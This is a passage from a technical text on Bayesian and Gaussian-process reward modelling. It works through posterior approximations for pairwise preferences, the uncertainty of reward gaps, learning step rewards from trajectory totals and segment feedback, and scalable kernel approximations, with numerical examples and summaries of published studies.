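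With little noise, the posterior is close to half of a bell curve. It rises steeply just above zero and has a long tail to the right. The Laplace approximation fits a normal curve at the peak, which is near the steep edge, so it misses most of the tail. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) shows the same failure on a one-dimensional test function. At one input, the approximation heavily underestimated both the mean and the spread of the exact posterior.

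Expectation propagation also gives a normal distribution, but one chosen to match the posterior's mean and variance instead of its peak. It replaces each comparison's likelihood with a normal factor and adjusts the factors in turn until they stop changing. With one comparison, it gives the exact mean and variance in the table. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) describes expectation propagation as more accurate than Laplace but slower in practice, and uses Laplace. For classification, a closely related problem, *Skew Gaussian Processes for Classification* (2020) finds that expectation propagation usually covers the posterior better.

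Neither method can represent the lopsided shape of the exact posterior. *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020) tested both on 45 random comparisons among 25 points, and neither matched the exact posterior well.

Under the probit likelihood, the exact posterior is a skew Gaussian process. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* describes a way to draw samples from it without rejecting any. But with n comparisons, the exact formulas involve an n-dimensional normal probability, which is computationally demanding, so *DT-PBO* (2025) still calls the posterior intractable and uses the Laplace approximation. General Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling works with any likelihood and can include uncertainty about the length scale and noise, which the other methods usually treat as known.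 But it needs many samples and a new run whenever feedback arrives.

The Laplace approximation is often good enough for ranking responses, since the order of the estimates may be right even when their sizes are wrong. Relying on it for the variance is riskier, especially if the fitted noise is small.

### The uncertainty of a difference

The variance of a gap between two rewards is

Var(r(a) − r(b)) = Var r(a) + Var r(b) − 2 Cov(r(a), r(b)).

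Before any feedback, the variance of the difference in reward between A and B is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. Ignoring the covariance would give 2, five times the correct value. Because the two summaries are so similar, much of the uncertainty about their rewards is shared, and the shared part doesn't affect which is better.

The mistake carries over to predictions. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, give the formula for a normal posterior. In the notation used here, the probability that a beats b is

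Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(2σ² + Var(r(a) − r(b))) ).

If the estimated rewards of two responses differ by 0.5 and the variance of the difference is 0.4, the probability that the response with the higher estimate is preferred is 70%. Ignoring the covariance between the two rewards lowers this to 62%. If both rewards were known exactly, the probability would be 76%, and the remaining uncertainty would come entirely from noise in the comparison.

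The variance of a single reward is a poor measure of how much the model has learned from comparisons. After A beats B once, the variance of A's reward is still 0.97, whereas a single score reduced it to 0.2. Even a million comparisons of A with B would only reduce it to 0.9, although the model's estimate of the difference between their rewards would by then be almost exact.

### Is the reward of a single response well defined?

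Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, object to measuring the uncertainty of a single response's reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, adding any term s(x) that depends only on the prompt x to the reward leaves preferences between responses to that prompt unchanged. Comparison data therefore cannot determine s(x), and they conclude that it is hard to give a single response's reward a sensible prior. They also note that disagreement between reward models about a response may reflect real uncertainty, or the models may have reached different but equivalent solutions.

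A Gaussian process answers part of this objection, because the prior gives a probability to every possible offset and the posterior is therefore a proper distribution. Suppose that all responses to a prompt share an unknown offset with variance 100. The variances of A and B rise to 101 and their covariance rises to 100.8, so the variance of the gap is

101 + 101 − 2 × 100.8 = 0.4,

exactly as before. Every prediction about which response a rater will prefer is also the same as before. The uncertainty of a gap is therefore well defined, whatever anyone assumes about the offset.

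This doesn't fix the uncertainty of a single reward. Of the variance of 101, 100 is the variance assumed for the offset, which comparisons between responses to that prompt can never correct. The assumption also affects methods that penalise uncertain responses by subtracting the standard deviation of their reward. If two responses have variances of 0.2 and 1, their penalties differ by 0.55. Adding the offset raises the variances to 100.2 and 101, and the penalties then differ by only 0.04. The feedback and the predicted preferences are the same with or without the offset, but with it the penalty barely distinguishes the two responses.

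One way to remove the offset in a prompt's rewards is to measure each reward relative to a reference response to that prompt. The variances then have a clear meaning, though they depend on the choice of reference. With several separately trained models, subtracting each model's average score for a prompt removes the offset before the models are compared. Xu and colleagues show that training methods that judge each response against others to the same prompt can work entirely from reward differences.

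Xu and colleagues' own solution is a model that reads both responses together and estimates the gap directly. They use its uncertainty to decide when to consult a stronger judge, an experiment that "Training a policy when the reward is uncertain" describes. The Gaussian-process approach is closer to this than the objection suggests. As *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* explains, a prior on rewards implies a prior on gaps. The covariance between the gaps r(a) − r(b) and r(c) − r(d) is

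k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d),

and any shared offset cancels out of it. The main difference is that gaps derived from a reward function have to add up. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, then A is better than C by 2. A model trained directly on pairs is under no such constraint and can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. That is a weakness if people have consistent preferences, and an advantage if they don't.

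The scale of the rewards is also undetermined. Multiplying every reward and the noise standard deviation σ by the same number changes no prediction, so the modeller has to fix either σ or the reward scale by convention.

### Combining comparisons with scores

A score can supply the missing level. In the example with the large offset, one score for A reduces the variance of its reward from 101 to 0.25, and B's from 101 to 0.65. Since comparisons and scores depend on the same reward function, combining them only requires multiplying their likelihoods:

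p(feedback | r) = ∏ Φ(zₙ) × ∏ N(yᵢ; r(xᵢ), σ²).

The first product covers the comparisons and the second the scores. The posterior isn't normal, so it needs one of the approximations above.

Suppose there is no offset and a rater gives A a score of 1, which puts the estimates for A and B at 0.8 and 0.64. If another rater then prefers B, B's estimate rises to 0.96 and A's falls to 0.76. B's estimate changes more because the score left B's reward more uncertain than A's. With comparisons alone, the two estimates would have moved by equal amounts in opposite directions.

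The model above assumes that both kinds of feedback measure the same thing. In practice, the numerical feedback often measures a substitute that is easier to obtain. In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) tuned five settings of a self-driving car's trajectory planner to suit one passenger. They used the passenger's comparisons of pairs of drives, which take more effort to collect, along with a numerical measure of how closely a simulated drive resembled those of a range of human drivers.

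They tried two ways of linking the sources. One treats the cheap measure and the passenger's reward as two correlated functions and estimates the correlation from the data. The other writes the passenger's reward as

r(x) = g(x) + δ(x),

where g is a Gaussian process fitted to the cheap scores and δ is a second one that learns the passenger's departures from them through comparisons.

Both combined methods started with 100 evaluations that needed no passenger feedback. A method that used only comparisons needed roughly 10 to 15 of them, or 20 to 30 drives, to find settings as good as those the combined methods had found from these evaluations alone. The combined method with a correction δ gave more consistent results over the five trials. Theiner and colleagues suggest this is because it doesn't have to estimate the correlation from so little data.

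However, the simulated passenger was the same kind of model as the proxy measure, fitted to a single driver. Real passengers may want driving that is quite unlike the human average, in which case the proxy scores would save fewer comparisons.

### Asking how sure the rater is

A rater can also report how confident they are. Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025), in *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, let people choose among four levels, from very confident to very uncertain. Each level l has its own noise scale uₗ, which replaces √(2σ²) in the likelihood:

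P(a beats b) = Φ( (r(a) − r(b)) / uₗ ).

The method uses four scales, chosen so that a more confident answer produces a larger estimated gap. People may mean different things by "confident" and "uncertain", so each user first judges pairs from a known reward function, and the method adjusts the scales to fit that user's answers.

The method was compared with three earlier Gaussian-process methods on simulated users. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and true reward functions, averaged over six runs.

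| Task | Comparisons | Best earlier method | With stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred room temperature | 50 | 0.909 | 0.995 |
| Importance of objects on a table | 50 | 0.800 | 0.965 |
| Driving choices | 100 | 0.725 | 0.876 |

These are large improvements, but the simulation calculated users' confidence from the true gap between the options. Each answer therefore included reliable information about the size of the gap that the other methods did not receive. Real people's confidence is likely to reflect the gap less accurately.

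The likelihood also leaves out part of what a hesitant rater conveys. Someone who finds two options nearly equal gives evidence that the gap between them is small, which should reduce the variance of that gap. But a large uₗ makes the answer almost uninformative, so the variance hardly changes. Peng and colleagues do reduce the variance near compared options, and reduce it more where people were confident, but they do this in a separate step with weights set by hand, so the result is not the posterior variance of their model.

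They criticise one earlier method for giving uniformly high variances after 17 comparisons that all involved the same temperature, 19°C. High variances are partly what the model should give, because comparisons provide information about differences between rewards but leave most of the uncertainty about individual rewards. The variance of the difference between each temperature's reward and the reward at 19°C would have been a better test.

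### Why comparisons hide disagreement

So far the noise variance has been the same for every response. Some responses divide opinion more than others, and a natural way to represent this is to have the reward model output two numbers for each response, a mean r and a standard deviation s. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study this model, in which

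P(a beats b) = Φ( (r(a) − r(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ).

They prove that comparisons alone can't determine r and s. As in the Bradley–Terry model, adding the same constant to every mean changes no probability. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number doesn't either. If two responses have means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1, the better one wins 76% of the time, just as it would if the means were 10 apart and the standard deviations were 10.

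An even vote is especially uninformative because, when two responses have equal mean rewards, the probability that a rater prefers either one is one half, whatever the standard deviations are. Two bland responses that everyone finds equally acceptable would split the vote, and so would two controversial ones that half the raters love and half hate.

Fang and colleagues solve this with two extra yes-or-no labels for individual responses, which they call anchors. Each label records whether the response is better than a fixed threshold, τ₁ or τ₂, with τ₁ < τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing the thresholds, and z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), then

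s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. One threshold would not be enough to determine both s and r, because a response could pass it 84% of the time by being either slightly better and very consistent, or much better and very divisive.

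The tests used four datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. Without anchors, the two-number model was about as accurate as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and its means and standard deviations were strongly correlated. Anchors weakened the correlation. For models trained on the MultiPref dataset, anchors from a small DeepSeek judge raised accuracy on the RewardBench test from 73.2% to 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry did slightly better on a second test, PPE-P, at 59.3% compared with 58.2%.

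Some of the improvement may have little to do with identifying the variance. The anchor labels came from other reward models and AI judges, so they gave the anchored models information about quality that the other models lacked. The labels also came from thresholding a single score per response, so they reflect how much that score varies among responses that the model represents similarly. This may differ from how much people disagree. Anchor labels from several people per response would measure disagreement more directly.

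Even when a model estimates s correctly, s describes noise rather than a lack of data. More labels make the estimate of s more accurate but don't push it towards zero, and the network can output an unjustifiably small s for a response unlike anything in the training data. A system that must measure both how divisive a response is and how uncertain the estimate is from lack of data also needs a posterior variance.

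### Learning from a crowd

If the feedback records who made each comparison, a model can explain some of the disagreement instead of treating it all as noise. Cohn and Specia did this for scores by giving raters related reward functions. Simpson and Gurevych do it for comparisons, with a model that also allows two people to agree about some things and differ about others. The reward of item a for person j is

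r(a, j) = t(a) + Σ_c v_c(a) w_c(j).

Here t is the consensus, each v_c is a pattern of taste, and w_c(j) is how strongly person j shares it. For books, one pattern might be a ranking of science fiction novels, with a positive weight for readers who agree with the ranking and a negative one for those who would reverse it. The functions t, v_c and w_c all have Gaussian-process priors, so the model can make predictions for new items and new people.

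They tested it on people's preferences among types of sushi. The table gives the share of held-out comparisons that each model predicted correctly.

| Training data | One function for everyone | Separate function for each person | Consensus plus personal tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 5 comparisons each | 65% | 67% | 71% |
| 100 people, 20 comparisons each | 65% | 83% | 84% |
| 5,000 people, 10 comparisons each | 65% | 75% | 76% |

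Sharing information between people helped most when each had made only five comparisons. When people had made more comparisons, learning a separate function for each person worked almost as well. Adding each person's age group, gender and region tended to make predictions worse, except in the smallest dataset.

A second experiment used crowd workers' judgements of which of two arguments from online debates was more convincing. For arguments left out of the training data, the model predicted the consensus with 79% accuracy, compared with 77% for a single shared function and 75% for a method that treated all differences between workers as errors. It predicted individual workers' choices with 72% accuracy, compared with 71% for the shared function. But its probabilities for those choices were slightly worse, with a cross-entropy of 0.58 against 0.56 (lower is better, and confident mistakes are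 penalised most). On the sushi data, both accuracy and probabilities had improved. Many workers in the argument experiment had made few comparisons, possibly too few to learn their tastes reliably.

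## Learning from totals and averages

Someone who watches a robot make a drink may be able to score the whole attempt but not each movement. A Gaussian process can still estimate the reward of each movement, and for totals and averages it needs no approximation. Any weighted sum of jointly normal rewards is normal, so the exact formulas for scores still apply with small changes.

For an attempt with steps x₁, …, xₙ, the model of its label y is

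y = a₁r(x₁) + … + aₙr(xₙ) + ε = aᵀr + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²).

Every weight aᵢ is 1 for a total and 1/n for an average. A step that the robot repeats three times gets a weight of 3 in the total. (Averaging several ratings of one input, as in "Estimating a reward function from noisy scores", is simpler because there is only one unknown reward.)

The noise is independent of the rewards, so the covariance between the reward at x and the label is the weighted sum of the covariances with each step:

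Cov(r(x), y) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ) = kₓᵀa

Var(y) = aᵀKa + σ².

As with a single score, the estimate is the covariance divided by the variance of the label, times the label:

m(x) = kₓᵀa · y / (aᵀKa + σ²)

v(x) = k(x, x) − (kₓᵀa)² / (aᵀKa + σ²).

With several labels, a matrix A holds one row of weights per label, and the formulas become

m(x) = kₓᵀAᵀ(AKAᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹y

v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀAᵀ(AKAᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹Akₓ.

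If each label scores a single step, A is the identity matrix and these formulas reduce to those for scores. A can include rows for single steps, segments and whole trajectories together. If some labels are noisier than others, the diagonal of the noise covariance matrix can hold different variances.

### Splitting a total between two steps

Suppose the robot grasps a bottle and then pours from it. The rewards of the two steps have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1. A person gives the attempt a total of 2, with noise variance 0.1.

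The label has variance 1 + 1 + 0.1 = 2.1, and its covariance with each step's reward is 1. Each reward therefore has a posterior mean of 2/2.1 = 0.952 and a posterior variance of 1 − 1/2.1 = 0.524. The two rewards have a posterior covariance of −0.476, which is negative because, for a given total, a higher reward for the grasp means a lower reward for the pour.

The variance of the sum of the two rewards has fallen from 2 to 0.095, while the variance of their difference is still 2. The label therefore almost determines the attempt's total reward but gives no information about which step was better. The even split of the estimates comes entirely from the prior.

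The covariance matters when the estimates are summed to get a total. Adding the two variances without the covariance would give the attempt a variance of 1.05 instead of 0.095. A system that stores only a variance for each step would therefore greatly overestimate the uncertainty about whole attempts that people had already scored.

Another attempt that shares a step can show which step earned the reward. Suppose the robot grasps the bottle the same way, shakes it instead of pouring, and gets a total of 0.

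| Step | Mean after one total | Variance after one total | Mean after both totals | Variance after both totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.645 | 0.355 |
| Pour | 0.952 | 0.524 | 1.232 | 0.384 |
| Shake | 0 | 1 | −0.587 | 0.384 |

The estimate for pouring rises even though the robot did not pour in the new attempt. The low total makes the grasp look less valuable, so pouring must have earned more of the original total of 2. The variance of the difference between grasping and pouring falls from 2 to 1.38.

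The rest of each attempt adds noise to the estimate of the grasp's reward. A total that includes one unfamiliar step is equivalent to a score for the grasp alone with noise variance 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. After ten attempts that each combine the grasp with a different unfamiliar step, the variance of the grasp's reward would be 0.099.

Learning step rewards from totals is slow when trajectories are long. With 100 independent steps, observing one total reduces the variance of each step's reward only from 1 to 0.990. The reductions across all steps add up to about one step's variance, however long the trajectory is.

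### What similar steps add

In the example, the two steps had zero covariance. If the kernel gives them a covariance of 0.8, the same total of 2 reduces each step's variance to 0.124 instead of 0.524. The label still doesn't reduce the variance of their difference, but that variance was only 0.4 before the label.

A trajectory's total also changes the estimates for similar steps outside that trajectory. Suppose a new grasp has a covariance of 0.8 with the old one and zero covariance with pouring. Observing the total for grasping and pouring raises the new grasp's estimate from 0 to 0.762 and lowers its variance to 0.695, although no labelled attempt has included it.

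The kernel can also misplace credit. Suppose the robot hovers for two nearly identical moments, whose rewards have a covariance of 0.8, and then presses an unrelated button. If the total is 3, the estimated reward is 1.15 for each moment of hovering and 0.64 for the button press. The hovering moments get more because their rewards rise and fall together and so account for more of the prior variance of the total, not because of anything in the label itself. If the button press had earned the whole reward, attempts with more or less hovering before the press would correct the estimates.

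Azizsoltani, Kim and colleagues (2019) used this posterior in *Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-existent* to infer the rewards of single steps from delayed totals. They first tested the method in a small grid world where they knew the true rewards. The error fell for about 100 trajectories and then levelled off, at a root mean square of 0.14 when the reward depended only on the state. More data didn't help because some states allowed only one action, so certain steps always occurred together and their individual rewards couldn't be worked out from the totals.

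They then trained policies for eight Atari games, using 200,000 steps of random play from each. In all but Alien and ChopperCommand, policies trained on the inferred rewards did much better than those trained on the delayed totals. In five games, they came close to policies trained on the true step rewards.

Results with people were weaker. A tutoring program in a discrete mathematics course used the inferred rewards to decide whether to show students a worked example or set them a problem. Overall, these students learned no more than students who got a random mix of the two. Students who started with better skills scored higher than similar students in the random group, but this comparison involved only 42 people.

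The amount of computation the method needs depends mainly on the number of labels. The team's hospital dataset had 210,494 hourly records from 5,928 visits, with one total per visit, so the method had to invert a matrix of at most 5,928 by 5,928.

### Reward redistribution by likelihood

In policy training, reward redistribution means converting one total into a reward for every step. The usual method trains a network μ(x) so that its outputs along a trajectory add up to the observed total R. *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025) gives each step's reward a probability distribution whose parameters depend on the state and action. Its network outputs an independent normal distribution for each step, with no kernel, so the method isn't a Gaussian process in the sense used here.

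A later version does have a kernel. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation*, use a network for the prior mean and a kernel for the covariance between steps. But they don't fit the model with the exact likelihood of the total, which would be normal with variance aᵀKa + σ². They construct a separate target for each step by subtracting the network's estimates for all the other steps from the total:

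r̃ᵢ = R − Σ_{t≠i} μ(xₜ).

They then treat these targets as noisy scores for the individual steps. In the example with a total of 2 and estimates that start at 0, the targets for grasping and pouring are both 2. The ordinary formulas for scores would count this one label as two and give each step a mean of 1.82 and a variance of 0.091, although the two rewards together should be about 2.

Xiao and Yu avoid the worst of this because they never use that posterior. They train the policy on the network's output μ, and training stops changing μ once its values add up to the total. The kernel only affects how strongly the error in the total changes each step's estimate during training.

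The fitted kernel settings are harder to justify. The gap between target and estimate, r̃ᵢ − μ(xᵢ), equals R minus the sum of all the estimates, so it is the same for every step in the trajectory. Perfectly correlated rewards would also produce equal gaps, so this likelihood favours long length scales even when the true reward is rough.

The method trained policies faster than three alternatives on four simulated robots that received only a total reward at the end of each attempt. One of the alternatives divides the total equally among the steps. The squared-exponential kernel was the best of three kernels on three of the robots and the worst on the fourth, a two-legged walker. Each result is an average of five runs, and none of the experiments tested the uncertainty. Azizsoltani and colleagues had used a Gaussian process for reward redistribution in 2019, with the exact posterior, although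 Xiao and Yu describe their own work as the first to do so.

### Credit from comparisons of trajectories

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for learning step rewards from comparisons of whole trajectories. The system keeps a posterior over the rewards and another over how actions change the state. In each round it

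1. draws two random samples from the posteriors and works out the best policy for each;
2. runs each policy once and asks which trajectory was better;
3. updates both posteriors.

When the posteriors are wide, the two samples differ a lot and the system tries very different behaviours. As the posteriors narrow, both policies settle on the behaviour that appears best.

The last stage uses the comparison to assign credit to single steps. One version uses linear regression. Its input is the difference between the two trajectories' visit counts for each state-action pair, and its label is ½ or −½ depending on which trajectory won. Another version uses the Gaussian-process formulas for totals. Because the totals are unobserved, it substitutes ½ for the winner's total and −½ for the loser's.

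This substitution is crude because a trajectory worth 9 that loses to one worth 10 gets −½, while a trajectory worth −10 that beats one worth −11 gets ½. It also makes the posterior variance too small for anything the two trajectories share. If a person prefers grasping and pouring to grasping and shaking, the answer depends only on the difference between pouring and shaking, so the variance of the grasp's reward should stay at 1. With the substituted totals and the same noise variance as before, it falls to 0.355. The regression on differences avoids this problem because the grasp's reward cancels out.

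The approximation did little harm in simulations. Novoseller and colleagues tested several versions of their system on three small tasks: a chain of six states, random environments with ten states, and a car that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. All versions clearly beat an earlier method that learned from comparisons, and came close to a system that was given the true reward of every step. The versions with Gaussian processes were often the best. In the six-state task, most versions learned faster when the simulated person made some mistakes, probably because the mistakes kept the system from settling too early on a small, easily found reward.

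The team also proved a guarantee about regret, the total reward lost compared with always following the best policy. For S states, A actions and T steps, the regret of the linear version eventually grows no faster than

S√(2AT log A),

with high probability. Because this grows with √T rather than T, the average loss per step approaches zero. The proof doesn't cover the Gaussian-process versions. Nor does it quite cover the linear version in the experiments, which used a narrower posterior because the one in the proof made the system explore too much.

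### What coarser feedback costs

Efroni and colleagues had an early answer to how much a learner loses by seeing only totals. They estimate the step rewards as

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹Dᵀy,

where each row of D counts how often a trajectory visited each pair of state and action. This is the posterior mean of a Gaussian process whose step rewards have independent priors of variance 1, with λ = σ². If the learner knows how actions change the state, its regret after K attempts of H steps is at most about SAH√K, ignoring logarithms. That method requires solving a computationally hard problem in every round. A practical alternative that samples from an approximate posterior has a bound of (SA)^(3/2)H√K, which is about seven times larger for 10 states and 5 actions.

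*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* studies whether it helps to divide each attempt into m equal segments and label each segment. The answer depends on the kind of label. If the labels are sums, the best achievable regret doesn't depend on m, apart from logarithmic factors.

The example of grasping and pouring suggests why. Suppose a person scored the two steps separately and the noise variance of 0.1 were split evenly between them. Each step's variance would fall to 0.048, and the total's variance would be 0.095, the same as with a single label. The learner would know more about the difference between the steps, but a policy's value is a total. A learner that chooses its own trajectories can also learn about differences by trying other combinations. Someone with a fixed set of old trajectories may not have that option, and could gain more from finer labels.

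The result also depends on noise accumulating with each step, so that shorter segments have less noise. If a person's error had a variance of 0.1 whether they scored one step or two, scoring two steps separately would leave their total with a variance of 0.18, which is higher than a single label for both steps would leave.

Binary labels behave very differently, because almost every label can be the same when the total reward is high. In this model, a person gives a segment a thumbs up with probability σ(total reward of the segment), where σ is the sigmoid function. If each attempt is labelled as a whole, an attempt worth 10 gets a thumbs down about once in 22,000 labels, and an attempt worth 8 about once in 3,000. Almost every label is therefore a thumbs up, and the learner can hardly tell the two attempts apart. If each attempt is instead split into five segments with equal reward, the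 probabilities of a thumbs up are 88% and 83% per segment, and the learner can detect the difference after a few hundred labels.

This produces an exponential factor of exp(H·r_max / 2m) in the regret, where r_max is the largest possible reward for one step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended both results to large state spaces, where the reward is a linear function of d known features. This corresponds to a Gaussian process whose kernel is an inner product of the features. With sum labels and known effects of actions, the regret grows as d√(HK), again regardless of m. With binary labels, no algorithm can guarantee a rate of growth below

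exp(H·r_max / 2m) · d√(Km).

The bound also contains √m, so adding segments eventually stops helping. The table shows the two factors for attempts whose largest possible total, H·r_max, is 10.

| Segments per attempt | Exponential factor | Exponential factor × √m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 | 148 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 10.5 |

The product is smallest when m = H·r_max, which makes a segment's largest possible total 1. With much shorter segments, every label is close to a coin toss. These are worst-case bounds, so they give only a rough scale for the number of segments.

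Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut each trajectory. In their analysis, cutting according to the features of the steps improves the regret only by logarithmic factors, and equal segments give the best bound. They assume that people judge all segments equally well, but a driving instructor may find it easier to judge a complete turn at a junction than ten seconds that start halfway through it.

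### Averages over groups

The same formulas apply when a label describes a group of separate inputs, such as the average satisfaction with all the answers a chatbot gave on one day. The covariance between the averages of groups G and G′ is the average of k(x, x′) over all pairs with x in G and x′ in G′. For continuous regions, this average becomes a double integral. *Aggregated Multi-output Gaussian Processes with Knowledge Transfer Across Domains* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) uses these formulas to estimate fine detail in air pollution and city statistics from averages over periods or districts.

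Averaging the inputs in each group and treating the result as one ordinary input is correct only if the reward is a linear function of the inputs. Suppose a group contains inputs at positions 0 and 10, and the kernel is squared-exponential with a length scale of 1. The average position is 5, but the group's label has almost no covariance with the reward at 5. *Variational Learning on Aggregate Outputs with Gaussian Processes* (Law, Sejdinovic and colleagues, 2018) tested this method on simulated data, where it did worse than giving every member of a group the same estimate.

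Law and colleagues mainly applied their method to malaria. Health authorities in one country reported case counts for 957 regions, and the team wanted the rate in each of 1,044,683 square kilometres. A rate can't be negative, so they modelled it as either the square or the exponential of a Gaussian process. A sum of squares or exponentials of normal variables isn't normal, so the exact formulas no longer hold. They therefore used a variational approximation, which searches for the normal distribution that best fits the posterior by raising a lower bound on the probability of the data.

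On simulated data with known rates, the two versions predicted about equally well. The square version's uncertainty was well calibrated, while the exponential version's was poorly calibrated, probably because it needed an extra approximation.

For the real data, the team could check predictions only against regional totals, and they warn that matching those totals is only weak evidence of accuracy on single squares. However, the square version consistently predicted more malaria along rivers, a known risk factor, even though the labels covered whole regions. A reward model can likewise predict the totals of new trajectories well and still assign the reward to the wrong steps.

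Group averages can also guide a search for the best input. In *Gaussian Process Bandits with Aggregated Feedback*, Zhang, Tsuchida and Ong (2022) propose the algorithm Gaussian Process Optimistic Optimisation (GPOO). It divides the inputs into a tree of smaller and smaller groups, observes the average reward of representative members of a group, and subdivides the groups that could still be best. A group with a low average can still contain the best input. If one group has ten inputs worth 1 each, and another has nine worth 0 and one worth 5, the second group contains the best input but has the lower average, 0.5 compared with 1. GPOO's guarantee therefore covers the average reward of the group it recommends, which approaches the reward of a single input only as the groups shrink.

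### Maxima, worst steps and remembered peaks

The exact formulas require weights that don't depend on the rewards. They work for a rater who always gives the final step double weight, since the weights are known in advance, but not for one who judges a drive by its most dangerous moment, since the rewards determine which moment counts.

Suppose two steps have independent priors with variance 1, and the label is the larger of the two rewards, without noise. If the label is 2, one step's reward is exactly 2 and the other's is lower, but either step could be the better one. Each step's posterior is therefore a mixture of a spike at 2 and a broad hump around 0, with mean 0.97 and variance 1.50, up from 1. If the label is 0, the variance falls to 0.34. With a total, the variance never rises, and it falls by the same amount whatever the label is.

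A rating based on the best moment someone remembers works the same way, and so does a label set by the worst step, with the signs reversed. Treating such a label as a total spreads the credit or blame over too many steps. If a 100-step drive gets −5 because of one near miss, the formulas for totals with independent steps give every step an estimate of about −0.05.

Approximate methods exist for some of these labels. Law and colleagues cite work on multiple-instance learning, where a group gets a positive label if at least one member is positive. In that setting, a variational Gaussian process can infer the labels of individual members. Another option is to ask the rater which step was worst. The label then becomes an ordinary score for that step, plus a comparison between it and every other step in the trajectory.

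## Scaling kernel uncertainty to neural reward models

The exact posterior formulas work well when there are a few thousand labels and each input is described by a short list of numbers. Reward models for language models rarely meet either condition.

With n labels, inverting the n × n kernel matrix takes about n³ operations, so doubling the number of labels multiplies the work by eight. For the 300,000 comparisons that Aouad and colleagues drew, the matrix would have 90 billion entries and fill 720 gigabytes of memory at double precision.

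The kernel also needs a useful distance between inputs. "Take two tablets a day" and "Take ten tablets a day" differ by one word, but one may be good advice and the other dangerous. Two paraphrases may share few words but deserve the same reward. Images have the same problem, since shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its pixels without changing what it shows. Practical methods therefore apply the kernel to embeddings and then approximate the Gaussian process.

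### Inducing points

One approximation summarises the reward function by its values u at m chosen inputs, called inducing points, with m much smaller than n. *Scalable Training of Inference Networks for Gaussian-Process Models* (2019) gives the assumed form of the posterior as q(r, u) = q(u) p(r | u), which means that the labels affect the rest of the reward function only through u. For scores with normal noise, the best q(u) has an exact formula, and the posterior variance becomes

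v(x) = k(x, x) − kᵤᵀKᵤ⁻¹kᵤ + kᵤᵀ(Kᵤ + GGᵀ/σ²)⁻¹kᵤ.

Here kᵤ holds the covariances between r(x) and u, Kᵤ is the covariance matrix of u, and G holds the covariances between u and the rewards at the n labelled inputs. The first two terms give the variance that would remain if u were known exactly, and the third adds the uncertainty about u. The computation inverts only m × m matrices and takes about nm² operations in total.

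If raters score the summary A and the limerick C from the earlier example once each, and A is the only inducing point, the exact variance of C's reward is 0.20. The approximation gives 0.992, about what it would be if nobody had rated C. *Contraction rates for sparse variational approximations in Gaussian process regression* (2021) finds that too few inducing points can make the estimates too smooth and the intervals too wide. Overestimating uncertainty is safer than underestimating it, but it wastes labels.

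Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2019), in *Rates of Convergence for Sparse Variational Gaussian Process Regression*, proved that the number of inducing points, m, can grow more slowly than the number of labels, n. With a squared-exponential kernel and normally distributed inputs in D dimensions, it is enough for m to grow like (log n)^D. Ignoring constants, this formula gives about 13 inducing points for 300,000 labels in one dimension and 159 in two. In five dimensions it gives more inducing points than labels, and embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Inducing points may still work if the embeddings lie close to a surface with few dimensions, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

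### Random Fourier features

Random Fourier features approximate the kernel instead. By Bochner's theorem, a kernel that depends only on x − x′ is an average of cosine waves with different frequencies, so a random sample of waves can stand in for it. For the squared-exponential kernel with length scale ℓ, the features are

φⱼ(x) = √(2/s) cos(wⱼᵀx + bⱼ), for j = 1, …, s,

and k(x, x′) ≈ φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). Each wⱼ comes from a normal distribution with variance 1/ℓ² in every direction, and each bⱼ is uniform between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed after the initial draw. The reward is then a weighted sum of s features, and *Random Fourier Features for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018) puts the cost of learning the weights at about ns² operations.

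The approximate covariance has a random error. When two inputs are so far apart that their true covariance is practically zero, a formula in *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015) gives this error a standard deviation of 1/√s for s features. The standard deviation is about 0.03 with 1,000 features, and halving it takes 4,000 features.

A more serious problem is that the model has only s unknown weights. Once the labels have determined all of them, the variance is low everywhere, even at inputs unlike any in the data. An exact Gaussian process would return to its prior variance at those inputs. Using too few features can therefore make the model overconfident, unlike using too few inducing points, which makes it overcautious.

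### Bayesian regression on an embedding

The last layer of an ordinary reward model already computes a weighted sum of features, r(x) = wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is an embedding of d numbers. Bayesian linear regression treats the embedding as known and the weights w as uncertain. If each weight has an independent prior with mean 0 and variance 1, then after n noisy scores

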